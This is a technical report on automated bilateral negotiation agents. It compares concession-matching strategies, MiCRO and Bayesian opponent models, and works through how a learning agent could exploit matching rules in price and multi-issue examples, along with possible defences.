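where both quantities are in the agent's own utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. $MIN$ is the lowest utility the agent asked for in any of its offers. $FYU$, the "full yield utility", is what the agent would get from the opponent's favorite deal. An agent should always be able to get that much, since the opponent would gladly accept.

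A rate of 0 means the agent never moved from its best deal, and 1 means it offered to give in completely. If the opponent's favorite deal is worth 0.2 to the agent and the agent's lowest demand was 0.6, its rate is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Dividing by $1 - FYU$ makes rates comparable between negotiations where the parties have a lot to lose and those where even the worst likely deal is worth 0.9.

The hard opponent, Hardliner, asked for its best deal every time. The soft one, Conceder Linear, lowered its demand at a steady rate over the talks, from the most it could get to the least. The researchers wanted simple, predictable opponents that gave the other agent time to show how it behaved, which ruled out, for example, an opponent that accepted the first offer.

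The agents had three minutes for each negotiation and played both sides of two scenarios. In one, a manufacturer of bicycle parts and a bicycle maker have strongly opposed interests on four issues, including price and delivery, with 180 possible deals. In the other, England and Zimbabwe negotiate over tobacco control, with five issues and 576 possible deals, and the two countries want the same thing on some points.

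The agents included all seven entrants in the 2010 ANAC contest and some standard strategies. One of these was Simple Nice Tit for Tat, a variant of relative matching. The table gives the results for 10 of the 13 agents.

| Agent | Place in ANAC 2010 | Rate against Conceder Linear | Rate against Hardliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent K | 1 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Yushu | 2 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| Nozomi | 3 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
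| IAMhaggler | 4 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| FSEGA | 5 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| IAMcrazyHaggler | 6 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Agent Smith | 7 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Simple Nice Tit for Tat | did not enter | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Boulware | did not enter | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Conceder Linear | did not enter | 0.43 | 1.00 |

Simple Nice Tit for Tat was the only one of the 13 strategies that the researchers classed as a "matcher", meaning that it conceded to the soft opponent, Conceder Linear, but not to the hard one, Hardliner. As its designers intended, it conceded almost as much to Conceder Linear (0.42) as Conceder Linear did against a copy of itself (0.43). Yushu, FSEGA and Boulware did the reverse, conceding to Hardliner but holding out against Conceder Linear.

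Baarslag and colleagues concluded that matching is less successful in tournaments because "it does not exploit the conceding strategies". The four best agents in the 2010 contest all conceded 0.20 or less to the soft opponent, waiting for better offers as it kept conceding.

The price example shows what a matcher gives up. Suppose a patient seller asks for 100 until the last round and then accepts the buyer's final bid if it is at least 40. A matching seller also opens at 100 but matches the amount of each concession the buyer makes. To avoid a stalemate, it lowers its price by 5 once if the buyer repeats the opening bid.

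| Buyer | Matching seller | Patient seller |
|---|---|---|
| Raises its bid by 6 a round, from 30 to 90 | sells at 66 | sells at 90 |
| Never moves from 45 | no deal | sells at 45 |
| Opens at 30 and matches the seller's concessions | sells at 65 | no deal |

The patient seller does better than the matching seller against the two buyers who ignore what the seller does. The matching seller forgoes 24 in one case and a gain of 5 in the other, because its firmness can't influence these buyers. It does better only against the third buyer, who responds to concessions. A test that uses only fixed opponents leaves out the case where matching works better.

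The evidence for the tournament verdict is also weaker than it looks. Simple Nice Tit for Tat didn't compete in the 2010 contest, and the study measured concessions, not the value of the deals. Among the seven agents that did compete, conceding little to the soft opponent, Conceder Linear, was only loosely related to success. The rank correlation between an agent's place and its concession rate against that opponent is about 0.29, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. IAMcrazyHaggler conceded almost nothing to any opponent and came sixth.

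Nozomi, which came third, shows that an agent can include some form of matching and still hold out against a conceder. Baarslag and his co-authors list its learning method as matching the opponent's compromises, but its concession rates of 0.20 and 0.22 put it among the agents that were firm with everyone.

The concession rate depends on the agent's lowest offer, so it doesn't measure what the agent would accept. An agent that never offers a poor deal could accept one and still appear firm. The researchers left acceptance for later work.

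### MiCRO's record

MiCRO, which answers new offers with minimal concessions, seems to contradict the idea that matching does badly in tournaments. In *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains*, de Jonge ran it against top agents from several years of the competition. According to Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues, who include de Jonge, it consistently outperformed each of them. MiCRO uses no opponent model or machine learning and has no parameters to tune.

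MiCRO had more mixed results in the competition itself, finishing ninth of 19 in 2022 and second of 15 in 2023. But a later analysis of the 2022 entrants found that MiCRO formed the best empirical Nash equilibrium among them.

Researchers look for such an equilibrium by running the agents against each other and treating the average scores as payoffs in a new game, in which each player chooses an agent to represent it. MiCRO is an equilibrium if, when everyone has chosen it, no player could score more by switching to another tested agent. The result covers only the tested agents, so a new agent could still do better against MiCRO.

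An agent can come ninth in a tournament and still be an equilibrium because tournaments and equilibrium tests weight opponents differently. In an invented example, a tough agent scores 0.90 against weak opponents and 0.60 against MiCRO, while MiCRO scores 0.70 against weak opponents and 0.75 against itself. If half the field is weak and half is MiCRO, the tough agent wins the tournament with an average of 0.75 to MiCRO's 0.725. But if everyone else uses MiCRO, a player who switches from MiCRO to the tough agent drops from 0.75 to 0.60. The equilibrium test doesn't measure how well an agent exploits weak opponents, which de Jonge concedes is a weakness of MiCRO.

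This partly reconciles MiCRO's record with the 2011 verdict. An agent that fails to exploit conceders loses a lot of utility when many of its opponents concede, but very little when they are firm. For someone building an agent, the likely mix of opponents matters more than a ranking from someone else's tournament.

Aguilera-Luzon and his co-authors found a similar pattern with more than two parties. ANAC negotiations involved three agents from 2015 to 2018. The multilateral version of MiCRO outperformed the winners from 2015, 2017 and 2018, and also formed an empirical equilibrium.

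#### The optimality proof and the test domains

De Jonge later proved that MiCRO is optimal among what he calls "consistent" strategies, under conditions that typically hold in ANAC's negotiation scenarios. Unlike the empirical equilibrium, the proof covers consistent strategies that nobody has written yet. But it doesn't limit what an opponent could gain with a strategy outside this class, and a learner that can make any offer in any order needn't be consistent.

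The conditions on the domain matter too, because MiCRO counts offers and ignores how far apart they are. Suppose both parties in the price example use MiCRO, the buyer moves first, and the only prices allowed are 40, 45, 50 and so on up to 90. The buyer moves up the list, the seller moves down, and they agree on 65. If 86, 87, 88 and 89 are also allowed, the seller can make four more offers that each lower its price by only 1, while the buyer still has to raise its offer by 5 every time, so they agree on 75.

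The parties' preferences and the Nash point have not changed. The seller gains 10 because the list has more prices at the seller's end. MiCRO's deals are fair only if the possible offers are spread so that both parties give up about the same amount as they move down their lists.

The three-issue example has this kind of balance when X, Y and Z must each go entirely to one side, which allows eight possible deals. Two MiCRO agents end up at either (3,5) or (5,3), depending on which of two equally good offers they make first. Both deals have a product of 15, the highest available when Y can't be split. The agents reach one of them without knowing anything about each other's preferences because the two lists mirror each other, with each side's values running 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0.

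De Jonge concluded that ANAC's traditional domains may be too simple to distinguish sophisticated negotiators, especially those that model their opponents. If counting offers is enough to reach a good deal, a better opponent model would help little. The result could also mean that the competing agents had poor models or used them badly, and MiCRO's scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. The proof partly supports de Jonge's reading because it ties MiCRO's success to properties of the domains.

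The domains are also small enough to suit MiCRO, which has to sort every possible deal. The two scenarios from the 2011 study have only 180 and 576 deals, so sorting them is trivial. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues stress that MiCRO is a tool for judging domains and other strategies, and that de Jonge didn't intend it for practical use. They recommend that anyone who tests a new negotiator on ANAC-style domains at least compare it with MiCRO. If the new negotiator can't beat MiCRO there, the test gives no evidence that it is worth the extra effort.

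### Whether people match concessions

People tend to answer concessions with concessions, though not by any of the formulas from the 1990s. The economists Matthew Backus, Thomas Blake, Bradley Larsen and Steven Tadelis studied haggling on more than 25 million eBay listings in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (2020). Buyers could offer less than the listed price, and sellers could accept, refuse or make a counteroffer. About a third of the exchanges ended in immediate agreement. In the longer ones, the economists found that buyers and sellers conceded gradually and reciprocally, which existing bargaining theories couldn't explain. Both sides also favored offers halfway between the two most recent ones.

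Whether splitting the difference counts as matching depends on how concessions are measured. Suppose a seller lists an item at 100, a buyer offers 30, and each then keeps proposing the midpoint of the last two offers. The seller asks 65, the buyer bids 47.5, the seller asks 56.25, and so on. Each concession closes half of the remaining gap, so the parties match perfectly as a share of the gap, but in money each concession is half the previous one (35, then 17.5, then 8.75).

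The offers converge on 53.3, with the seller coming down by 46.7 and the buyer coming up by 23.3. Under absolute matching, the same openings would have led to 65. In general, if the first offer is $x_0$ and the reply is $x_1$, the offers converge on $(x_0 + 2x_1)/3$, so the reply counts for twice as much as the opening. A norm that seems even-handed at every step can therefore favor whoever makes the second offer, who gains more from an extreme offer than the opener does.

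The eBay data show what people do, but the economists didn't assign concessions at random. If the buyer and seller are both unsure what an item is worth, both may make large concessions because of that uncertainty rather than in response to each other.

In 1975, the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to take a group of juvenile delinquents to the zoo for two hours. Of the 24 students who heard only this request, 17% agreed. Another 24 were first asked to work as unpaid counselors for two hours a week for at least two years, and they refused. When the same person then asked about the zoo, 50% agreed. Cialdini proposed that the students treated the smaller request as a concession and felt that they should make one in return. In a second experiment, the advantage disappeared when a different person made the smaller request, which fits this explanation because that person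 hadn't conceded anything.

The groups were small, but Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated the main comparison in 2021 and again found the effect. The students responded to a concession in which the researchers gave up nothing, because the researchers had never expected anyone to agree to the first request.

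## How a learner exploits a matching opponent

Cialdini's students responded to a concession even though the researchers gave up nothing by making it. A program that matches concessions by formula responds this way every time, and an opponent that knows the formula can plan around it. Bargaining then becomes a control problem, in which the learner chooses inputs (its offers) to steer a system whose response (the matching agent's next offer) it knows or can learn.

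Except for the results credited to Lee and Chang, the calculations below are this report's own. They apply the published formulas to the price and three-issue examples. Unless otherwise noted, the buyer is the learner and speaks first in each round, and the seller copies the buyer's latest move without adding noise.

### What the learner has to keep track of

In a control problem, the state is whatever the controller needs to know to predict the next response. Against a seller that copies the latest move, the state is the seller's last price, the buyer's last bid and the time left. If the seller uses a lag or a window, the state also includes some earlier bids. Against MiCRO, the learner has to remember which offers each side has already made.

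Often the learner needs only the two opening offers to predict how a matching seller will answer any bid. If the buyer opens at 30 and the seller at 100, absolute matching keeps the sum of their offers at 130, so the seller answers a bid of $b$ with $130 - b$, regardless of earlier bids. Under relative matching, the seller answers with $3000/b$.

With a longer window or several issues, the learner can search possible sequences of offers by computer, or try them out and keep those that work best. In *Acquisition of a Concession Strategy in Multi-Issue Negotiation*, Yasumura, Kamiryo and colleagues (2009) used trial and error in the form of reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices that lead to high rewards. Their agent infers the state of the negotiation from the offers and learns how to concede. They wanted deals that were good for both sides, but the same method would train an exploiter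 if the reward counted only the learner's own utility.

### Identifying the rule from the offers

Negotiators keep their preferences and methods to themselves. The survey *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* describes opponent modeling as a way around this secrecy, since an agent can use the offers they exchange to infer what its opponent won't disclose. Chang notes that an agent that knows its opponent's bidding strategy can compute the best reply to it. If the agent already knows the strategy's general formula, it only has to estimate the parameters, which it can do with regression. When the formula is unknown, researchers have usually trained neural networks on large records of past bids.

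Hou (2004), in *Predicting agents tactics in automated negotiation*, used non-linear regression, which adjusts a formula's parameters to fit the observed offers as closely as possible. Hou's agent needed only the opponent's previous offers and got better deals than agents using existing tactics. A related technical report, *Modelling Agents Behaviour in Automated Negotiation*, uses the method to predict the opponent's deadline and reservation value, so that the agent can leave hopeless negotiations early and keep other negotiations from breaking down.

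Hou assumed the opponent uses a single tactic throughout. Brzostowski and Kowalczyk (2006), in *Adaptive Negotiation with On-Line Prediction of Opponent Behaviour in Agent-Based Negotiations*, allowed for opponents that mix a time-dependent schedule with a response to the other side's behavior. Their method used only the offers in the current negotiation.

For the matching rules, a simple linear regression goes a long way. The learner explains each cut in the seller's price by the buyer's recent raises:

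$$a_{k-1} - a_k = c_0 + c_1(b_k - b_{k-1}) + c_2(b_{k-1} - b_{k-2}) + \dots$$

Here $b_k$ is the buyer's bid in round $k$ and $a_k$ is the seller's reply. An absolute matcher with a lag of one gives $c_1 = 1$ and zeros elsewhere, and a lag of two moves the 1 to $c_2$. For a seller on a straight-line schedule, only $c_0$ is nonzero. If the seller gives a quarter of the weight to absolute matching and the rest to a schedule, $c_1$ is one quarter. For the percentage rules, the learner uses the logarithms of the prices. Relative matching then gives a single coefficient of 1, while averaged matching over three moves gives three coefficients of 1, which hints at the weakness of averaged matching.

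The buyer has to vary its raises for this to work. If it raises by 5 every round, an absolute matcher comes down by 5 every round, and so does a seller whose schedule happens to fall by 5. If it raises by 2 and then by 8, the matcher comes down by 2 and then by 8, while the seller on a schedule still comes down by 5 each time.

Regression can also settle on the wrong parameters. Brzostowski and Kowalczyk's later paper, *An Efficient Technique for Detecting Time-dependent Tactics in Agent Negotiations*, proposes a less computationally demanding test for opponents on a fixed schedule. It transforms the series of offers into numbers that describe the shape of the concession curve. A simple check based on the same idea, though not their formula, is to compare how total concessions grow when the number of rounds doubles. On the schedule used in Chang's thesis, the total concession after four rounds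 divided by the total after two is $2^{1/c}$, whatever the seller's limits or deadline. The ratio for six rounds against three should be the same. If the two ratios differ, the seller isn't following that kind of schedule.

All of this takes several offers, but the learner has to make its opening offer before it sees any reply. Under both absolute and relative matching, the final price depends on the opening offers. A learner with no prior knowledge will therefore usually need an earlier negotiation with the same agent, or with a copy of it, to know how to open.

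### Opening with an extreme offer

Suppose the seller matches percentages and opens at 100, and the buyer bids 10, 20 and 25. When the bid doubles to 20, the seller halves its price to 50. When the bid rises by a quarter to 25, the seller lowers its price to 40, its reservation value. The buyer accepts and takes the whole surplus of 50, even though all its bids were below 40.

Any opening bid of 16 or less can do this, because the seller reaches 40 once the buyer has multiplied its first bid by 2.5. A buyer that opens at 1 only has to raise its bid to 2.5. Absolute matching is harder to exploit, since lowering the opening bid by one unit lowers the final price by only half a unit.

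| Buyer's opening bid | Price, relative matching | Price, absolute matching |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 54.8 | 65 |
| 20 | 44.7 | 60 |
| 16 | 40 | 58 |
| 10 | 40 | 55 |
| 0 | rule fails | 50 |

If an opening bid of 30 counts as plain play, a buyer that opens at 10 instead gains 14.8 against the relative matcher and 10 against the absolute matcher. The seller falls short of the Nash point by 25 in the first case and 10 in the second. If the buyer can't bid below zero, the absolute matcher never sells for less than 50.

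Lee and Chang warn that an exaggerated opening offer weakens all the matching rules, including the absolute one. It can even eliminate the advantage that percentage matching gives a buyer, because the opponent's opening offer helps set the midpoint. If the buyer opens at 30 and the seller at 300, the midpoint is 165. When the seller comes down to 100, the buyer's bid reaches its limit of 90. A deal at that price is far below the midpoint, but the buyer gains nothing from it.

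A learner that opened normally may still be able to gain the advantage of a low opening later. Suppose it opens at 30, experiments a little, discovers that the seller uses absolute matching, and then drops its bid to 10. The seller's target rises to 120, but its upper limit keeps its price at 100. If the seller doesn't store the 120 target, the two offers now add up to 110 and will meet at 55, just as if the buyer had opened at 10. The seller can prevent this by storing the unrestricted target. A protocol that forbids retreats also prevents it. One example is the monotonic concession protocol that Chang describes, in which each offer must be worth less to its maker than the one before.

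If the seller hasn't yet named a price, it can also answer an extreme opening bid with an extreme price of its own. Against a bid of 10, an absolute matcher should open at 120 to end at 65. To do this, the seller needs some idea of a fair price, which matching seemed to make unnecessary. If both sides reason this way, whoever opens second has the advantage.

### Collecting several times on one concession

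An averaged matcher with a window of $\gamma$ moves concedes $\gamma$ times in response to each concession. The buyer in Lee and Chang's example kept conceding, but a learner can do better by conceding once and then holding its offer.

When the window is three, the buyer bids 30 four times so that the seller has enough offers to use its rule, then raises its bid to 41 and repeats it.

| Round | Buyer's bid | Seller's reply, relative | Seller's reply, averaged |
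|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 41 | 73.2 | 73.2 |
| 6 | 41 | 73.2 | 53.5 |
| 7 | 41 | 73.2 | accepts 41 |

The relative matcher responds once and then waits for another raise, but the averaged matcher keeps cutting its price after the buyer has stopped raising its offer. By the seventh round its target is 39.2, below its limit of 40, so it accepts 41. It gains 1 from the deal, 24 less than at the Nash point.

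Most of that loss comes from the rule itself. A buyer who raises its bid by 5 a round from 30, without knowing the rule, gets the same seller to accept 50 in the fifth round. The learner's knowledge of the rule accounts for only 9 of the seller's shortfall of 24.

The general pattern follows from rearranging the formula. The seller's price multiplied by the buyer's last $\gamma$ bids always gives the same product. If the buyer starts by repeating its opening bid $b_1$ and later repeats the price $p$ at which the two sides meet,

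$$p = (a_1 b_1^{\gamma})^{1/(\gamma+1)}$$

With a window of three, the buyer's opening counts three times as much as the seller's, and the price is about 40.5. A longer window here gives the opponent more influence over the outcome, even though it looks more cautious because it takes more evidence into account. Taking the $\gamma$-th root of the fraction makes the rule a true average and brings the meeting price back to 54.8.

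### Giving up what costs little

When a negotiation covers several issues, a learner can gain without ever making an offer that looks unreasonable. In the three-issue example, the learner only has to give up X. An opponent that matches that concession, as measured by its own utility, ends up at (5,3) instead of the Nash point.

When the agent matches concessions absolutely, measured in its own utility, its demand and the learner's offer always add up to the same number, whichever concessions the agent chooses. If the agent opens by demanding everything, worth 6, and the learner opens by offering nothing, they meet when the learner's offer is worth 3 to the agent. The learner can choose any deal with that value, so it chooses the one that is best for itself. It proposes to keep Y and Z, and the agent accepts because its own next demand would have been worth no more. The learner therefore gets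 all the extra value from trading issues.

To choose which issue to concede, the learner needs to know how much the agent values each one, and it can infer this from the agent's replies. Suppose the agent concedes Z before anything else. If the learner offers a third of X, which is worth 1 to the agent, the agent gives up all of Z. If the learner withdraws that offer and instead offers a third of Y, the agent gives up two thirds of Z. If the learner offers a third of Z, the agent gives up a third of Z in return. These replies are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, the same as the agent's weights on X, Y and Z.

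The learner loses only time in these experiments, because when it withdraws a concession, the absolute matcher withdraws its own and both return to where they started. This cancellation also stops an opponent from profiting by moving back and forth.

Under relative matching, the opening offer also affects the deal. If the learner starts by offering a fifth of X, worth 0.6 to the agent, the product of demand and offer is 3.6, and the two meet at a deal worth about 1.9 to the agent. The learner gives up a little under two thirds of X, keeps everything else, and gets 5.4. In experiments, a learner that Chang trained against relative tit-for-tat also ended up with Y and Z.

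Lee and Chang noticed that an opponent can make a small concession and get a large return, but they saw this as an opportunity. When both sides look for offers that please the other while giving up little themselves, it helps both find better deals. If only the learner looks, the deal may still be efficient, as (5,3) is, but the matching agent doesn't get its share of the improvement.

### Using delay

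A pure matching agent concedes nothing to an opponent that waits, because it only matches concessions. Waiting works when the designer has added a schedule of concessions to avoid deadlock. Suppose the seller gives three quarters of the weight to a schedule that falls by 6 a round, from 100 to 40, and one quarter to absolute matching. A buyer that raises its bid by 5 a round from 30 agrees on about 65 after seven more rounds. A buyer that repeats 30 until the deadline, ten rounds after the opening, can then accept a price of 42.

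Discounting reduces this gain but may not remove it. If both parties' gains shrink by a tenth each round, the patient buyer's gain of 48 is worth 16.7 by the deadline, while the cooperative buyer's gain of 25 is worth 12.0 when it makes its deal. The seller could make waiting less attractive by giving more weight to matching, but more talks would then fail.

Discounting gives a learner facing a pure matcher a reason to settle quickly. Under absolute matching, the size of the learner's steps doesn't affect the final price, so it gains nothing by taking small ones. A buyer that opens at 30 can bid 65 in the second round and settle at that price. Each side's gain of 25 is then worth 22.5 after discounting, compared with 12.0 if the buyer had raised its bid by 5 a round. Both sides benefit from the learner's use of the matching rule.

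The buyer could combine the two tricks by opening at 10 and then bidding 55. Its gain is then worth 31.5 and the seller's 13.5. The seller does clearly worse than in a quick deal at 65, but slightly better than against an honest, slow buyer.

Lags give an opponent with good timing a greater chance to exploit the matcher. For example, an absolute matcher with a lag of two copies the buyer's second-most-recent move rather than the latest one.

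| Round | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bids 30 | asks 100 |
| 2 | bids 90 | asks 100 |
| 3 | bids 30 | asks 40 |
| 4 | accepts 40 | |

In the second round, the seller rejects the buyer's bid of 90 because it is about to ask for 100, and its acceptance rule, which dates from the 1990s, accepts only bids at least as good as its next counteroffer. In the third round, the seller makes a concession in return for a raise of 60 that the buyer has already withdrawn. It would retaliate for the withdrawal one round later, but the talks end first. The buyer risks little by bidding 90, since a deal at that price would have left it no worse off than no deal.

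With a lag of one, the seller would have accepted 90. A designer who wants a longer lag can prevent this exploit by having the agent match only concessions that the opponent has not withdrawn.

### Flooding MiCRO with new offers

MiCRO counts every new offer it receives as a concession, even one it would never accept. Suppose the allowed prices run from 5 to 100 in steps of 5, and the seller uses MiCRO. A buyer that opens at 5 and raises its bid by one step a round makes seven bids below the seller's limit of 40, and the seller comes down a step each time. After ten rounds the buyer has bid 50, the seller is asking 55, and the buyer accepts. If the buyer had opened at 30, it would have paid 65.

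The damage depends on how many worthless offers the rules allow. If the buyer can also bid 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 13, those bids bring the seller from 100 down to 40. An absolute matcher would have come down by only 12 in response to the same bids.

The order of offers also matters. In the three-issue example with indivisible issues, two MiCRO agents end at either (3,5) or (5,3). A learner can ensure (5,3) by holding that offer back.

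| Learner proposes (learner's utility, agent's utility) | The agent's best new offer is worth, to itself | Agent's reply |
|---|---|---|
| (6,0) | 6 | rejects |
| (3,1) | 5 | rejects |
| (4,2) | 4 | rejects |
| (5,3) | 3 | accepts |

Both sides would prefer (5,3) to the second and third proposals. The learner makes them only to use up the agent's best offers, at no risk, because the agent is still holding out for more. The word "consistent" in de Jonge's optimality proof seems meant to exclude this kind of play.

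A designer could repair the counting rule by making the agent ignore offers below its reservation value, which stops the attack with low prices. The agent could also ignore any offer that is no better for it than one it has already received. That would catch an opponent that proposes bad deals at random, but not the learner in the table, whose offers improve every time because they are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the agent. To stop that learner, the agent would have to consider what the offers are worth to the other side, but MiCRO is appealing because it doesn't need to do this.

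### Whether tit-for-tat resists exploitation

De Jonge writes that MiCRO "can hardly be exploited", and has made much the same claim about tit-for-tat in general. The claim is largely true of one version of tit-for-tat. An absolute matcher with a lag of one, bargaining over a single price within its limits, can't lose anything to clever sequences of offers once both sides have opened. Suppose the buyer bids 30, 60, 35 and then 65. The seller asks 100, 70 and 95, and then accepts 65, as it would have if the buyer had raised its bids steadily.

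Lee and Chang's two-issue simulations also support the case for absolute matching. Against a Boulware, which holds out until close to the deadline, absolute matchers got an average utility of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their opponents got 0.50. A Boulware doesn't try to exploit its opponent, but the rules that are weakest in theory still did worst against it. Relative matchers got 0.57 and their opponents 0.64, while averaged matchers got 0.38 and their opponents 0.78.

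The absolute matcher's lead shows that it is hard to beat through stubbornness, but not that it is hard to exploit. The simulation always applies the rule's noise term in the matcher's favor, and these negotiations averaged about 170 rounds, so the noise had a long time to add up. A Boulware also has no way of noticing that a lower opening offer, or conceding on an issue it values less, would get it a better deal.

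The claim fails for opening offers because the rule doesn't check whether they are reasonable. It also fails when the learner can choose which issue to concede, and when a window or lag separates a concession from its repayment. In all these cases, the matcher repays concessions as it measures them, and the learner has found a move that the matcher counts as giving up more than the learner actually does.

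Absolute matching can give the agent a guarantee against extreme openings if the agent treats every offer below its reservation value as equal to no deal. The seller in the price example then counts any bid under 40 as 40. A buyer that climbs from 10 to 40 gets no concession in return, and the two sides meet at 70, however low the buyer began. In utility terms, an agent that opens by demanding its maximum always gets at least half of that maximum if there is a deal. This change does not prevent the cheap-issue attack, because (5,3) already gives the agent exactly half.

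The guarantee makes deadlock more likely when both sides use it. A buyer with the same rule, a limit of 90 and an opening bid of 30 would treat any price above 90 as 90 and insist on meeting at 60. The seller insists on 70, so they never agree, though they would have settled on 65 under ordinary absolute matching. MiCRO with a filter for unacceptable offers can stall even sooner, because the seller ignores the opening bid of 30, the buyer ignores the opening price of 100, and both repeat those offers until the deadline.

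## Adding a Bayesian model of the opponent's preferences

In the three-issue example, an agent that matches concessions in its own utility ends up at (5,3) because it can calculate what it gains from the learner's offer but not how much utility the learner gives up. It can try to estimate that loss from the offers. In Bayesian tit-for-tat, the agent updates this estimate after every offer and uses it to choose a matching reply.

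With an estimate of the learner's weights, the agent can choose, from all the offers worth the same to itself, the one the learner probably likes best. It can also judge whether the learner's last move was a real concession, or estimate the Nash point and aim for that instead of half its maximum. An agent can do any of these without the others, and not all of them protect it. A matcher that knew the learner's weights perfectly but still matched concessions in its own utility would get 3 instead of 4, just as before.

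### Learning weights from offers

*Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (Hindriks and Tykhonov, 2008) describes a method, which several later agents adopted, for learning an opponent's preferences within a single negotiation. A negotiation typically lasts about 5 to 30 moves, which is too little evidence to fit an arbitrary utility function, so the method first narrows the set of possible functions.

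They assume that the opponent's utility is a weighted sum, scaled so that its best deal is worth 1. Each hypothesis about the weights is a ranking of the issues by importance, since a ranking is usually enough to find good trades. With $n$ issues, the least important has rank 1 and the most important has rank $n$, and an issue of rank $r$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{2r}{n(n+1)}$$

With three issues, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. These are the learner's real weights divided by their total, so the method can get them exactly right here. It couldn't match an opponent's weights of 1, 1 and 10, because no ranking gives an issue more than half of the total.

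The agent also has to learn which outcomes the opponent prefers on each issue. Under each hypothesis, the opponent's score for an issue rises steadily with the value, falls steadily, or peaks somewhere in between. A buyer's score for price, for example, falls as the price goes up. The agent averages all the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, so these simple shapes can combine to approximate a more complicated one.

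To learn from an offer, the agent needs to know how likely the opponent was to make it under each hypothesis. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that the opponent opens with its favorite deal and then concedes at a steady pace, so that its offer at time $t$ should be worth about $u'(t) = 1 - 0.05t$ to itself. The further an offer's value under a hypothesis is from this figure, the less likely the offer is:

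$$P(b_t \mid h) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-\frac{(u(b_t \mid h) - u'(t))^2}{2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $u(b_t \mid h)$ is what offer $b_t$ would be worth to the opponent if hypothesis $h$ were true, and $\sigma$ sets how closely the agent expects the opponent to follow the assumed pace. The agent then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each hypothesis's probability by this likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

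Suppose the agent in the three-issue example considers only two hypotheses about the learner's weights on X, Y and Z: the true one, (1,2,3), and the agent's own weights, (3,2,1). Each has a prior probability of 0.5. The learner's opening demand for everything is worth 1 under either hypothesis, so it gives no information about the weights. The learner then gives up X and demands Y and Z. The expected utility is now 0.95, and $\sigma$ is 0.15.

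| Hypothesis | Value of Y and Z to the learner | Distance from 0.95 | Likelihood, without the constant | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2,3) | 5/6, or 0.833 | 0.117 | 0.739 | 0.985 |
| (3,2,1) | 3/6, or 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.011 | 0.015 |

After one concession, the agent is almost certain that X matters little to the learner. If $\sigma$ were 0.3, the probability of the true hypothesis would rise only to 0.74. A small $\sigma$ makes the agent learn faster, but Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that overestimating the certainty it represents may lead to incorrect results.

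Using only two hypotheses also makes the task look easier than it is. With all six rankings and equal priors, the same offer raises the probability of each of the two rankings that put X last to about 0.40. The agent has learned that X is probably the learner's least important issue, but nothing about whether Y or Z comes first. If the learner next gives up half of Y, the probability of the true ranking rises to 0.69, and that of the ranking with Y and Z swapped falls to 0.25.

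#### What the steady-pace assumption does

Buron, Guessoum and Ductor (2019) say in *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* that the method assumes only that the opponent concedes at a roughly constant rate, which they consider a mild assumption compared with what other methods require. But it matters a great deal when an opponent stops conceding.

Suppose the learner demands Y and Z and then keeps repeating that demand. The utility that the agent expects the learner to ask for falls by 0.05 each time. From the seventh demand on, that value is closer to 0.5 than to 0.833, so each repetition counts as evidence for the wrong hypothesis. With the two hypotheses above, the probability of the true one is still 0.81 after the twelfth demand but only 0.04 after the thirteenth, even though the learner has told the agent nothing new. A builder could avoid this by updating only on new offers, or by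 estimating the opponent's pace along with its weights.

Hindriks and Tykhonov suggest a check on whether the model is learning. If the probabilities stay nearly equal after many offers, the opponent may be bidding more or less at random. The agent could then switch to a Boulware strategy and wait for an acceptable offer. The check would miss the stubborn learner, though, because its probabilities are wrong but far from equal.

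#### Making the method fast enough

A complete hypothesis combines one ranking of the issues with one shape for each issue, so $n$ issues and $m$ possible shapes give $n! \times m^n$ hypotheses. With ten issues and ten shapes, that is about 36 quadrillion.

Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore also give an approximate version that learns about each issue separately. It replaces the rankings with a short list of possible weights for each issue (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on). With ten weights and ten shapes per issue, the agent has only 200 hypotheses to update. When it updates one issue, it treats its average estimates for the others as correct. It has to use the averages from before the latest offer, or changes to the issues it updates first will affect those it updates last.

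### Choosing better offers

Hindriks and Tykhonov tested the model in an agent that used it only to choose better offers. The agent holds its own utility constant and looks for the offer at that level that the opponent would like most. When it can't find an improvement, it lowers its target by a fixed step instead of matching the opponent's concessions.

They compared it with two other strategies. One, Trade-off, uses public knowledge about the issues to make offers that resemble the opponent's. The other, ABMP, concedes without considering what the opponent wants. In a negotiation over a service, with four issues and 810,000 possible deals, each strategy played the dealer against a buyer using Trade-off.

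| | Bayesian dealer | Trade-off dealer | ABMP dealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer's utility | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Buyer's utility | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Both sides did much better with the Bayesian dealer than with ABMP. Compared with Trade-off, the dealer gained 0.05 and the buyer lost 0.01. Giving the Bayesian dealer prior knowledge of the issues did not change the result.

The model helped most in a five-issue negotiation over a job, where only the Bayesian agents reached deals close to the Pareto frontier. It helped less in a ten-issue labor dispute with over seven million possible deals, where the researchers used the approximate version. The Bayesian agents and Trade-off both stayed near the frontier, and the Bayesian agents' deal was worth somewhat more. But without prior knowledge, the Bayesian agent sometimes made an offer considerably worse for both sides than an earlier one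 of its own.

The opponent used Trade-off in every test, so it was also looking for offers that suited both sides. The researchers left the accuracy of the learned preferences for later work. The results show that the model was good enough to find efficient deals with a cooperative partner, which is a weaker test than protecting a matcher from an uncooperative one.

### Recognising selfish moves

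Hindriks and Tykhonov, with Catholijn Jonker, later combined the model with matching in the Mirroring Strategy of 2009. A short paper from that year, *Using opponent models for efficient negotiation*, describes using the model to find Pareto-optimal offers and to avoid exploitation by mirroring the opponent's moves.

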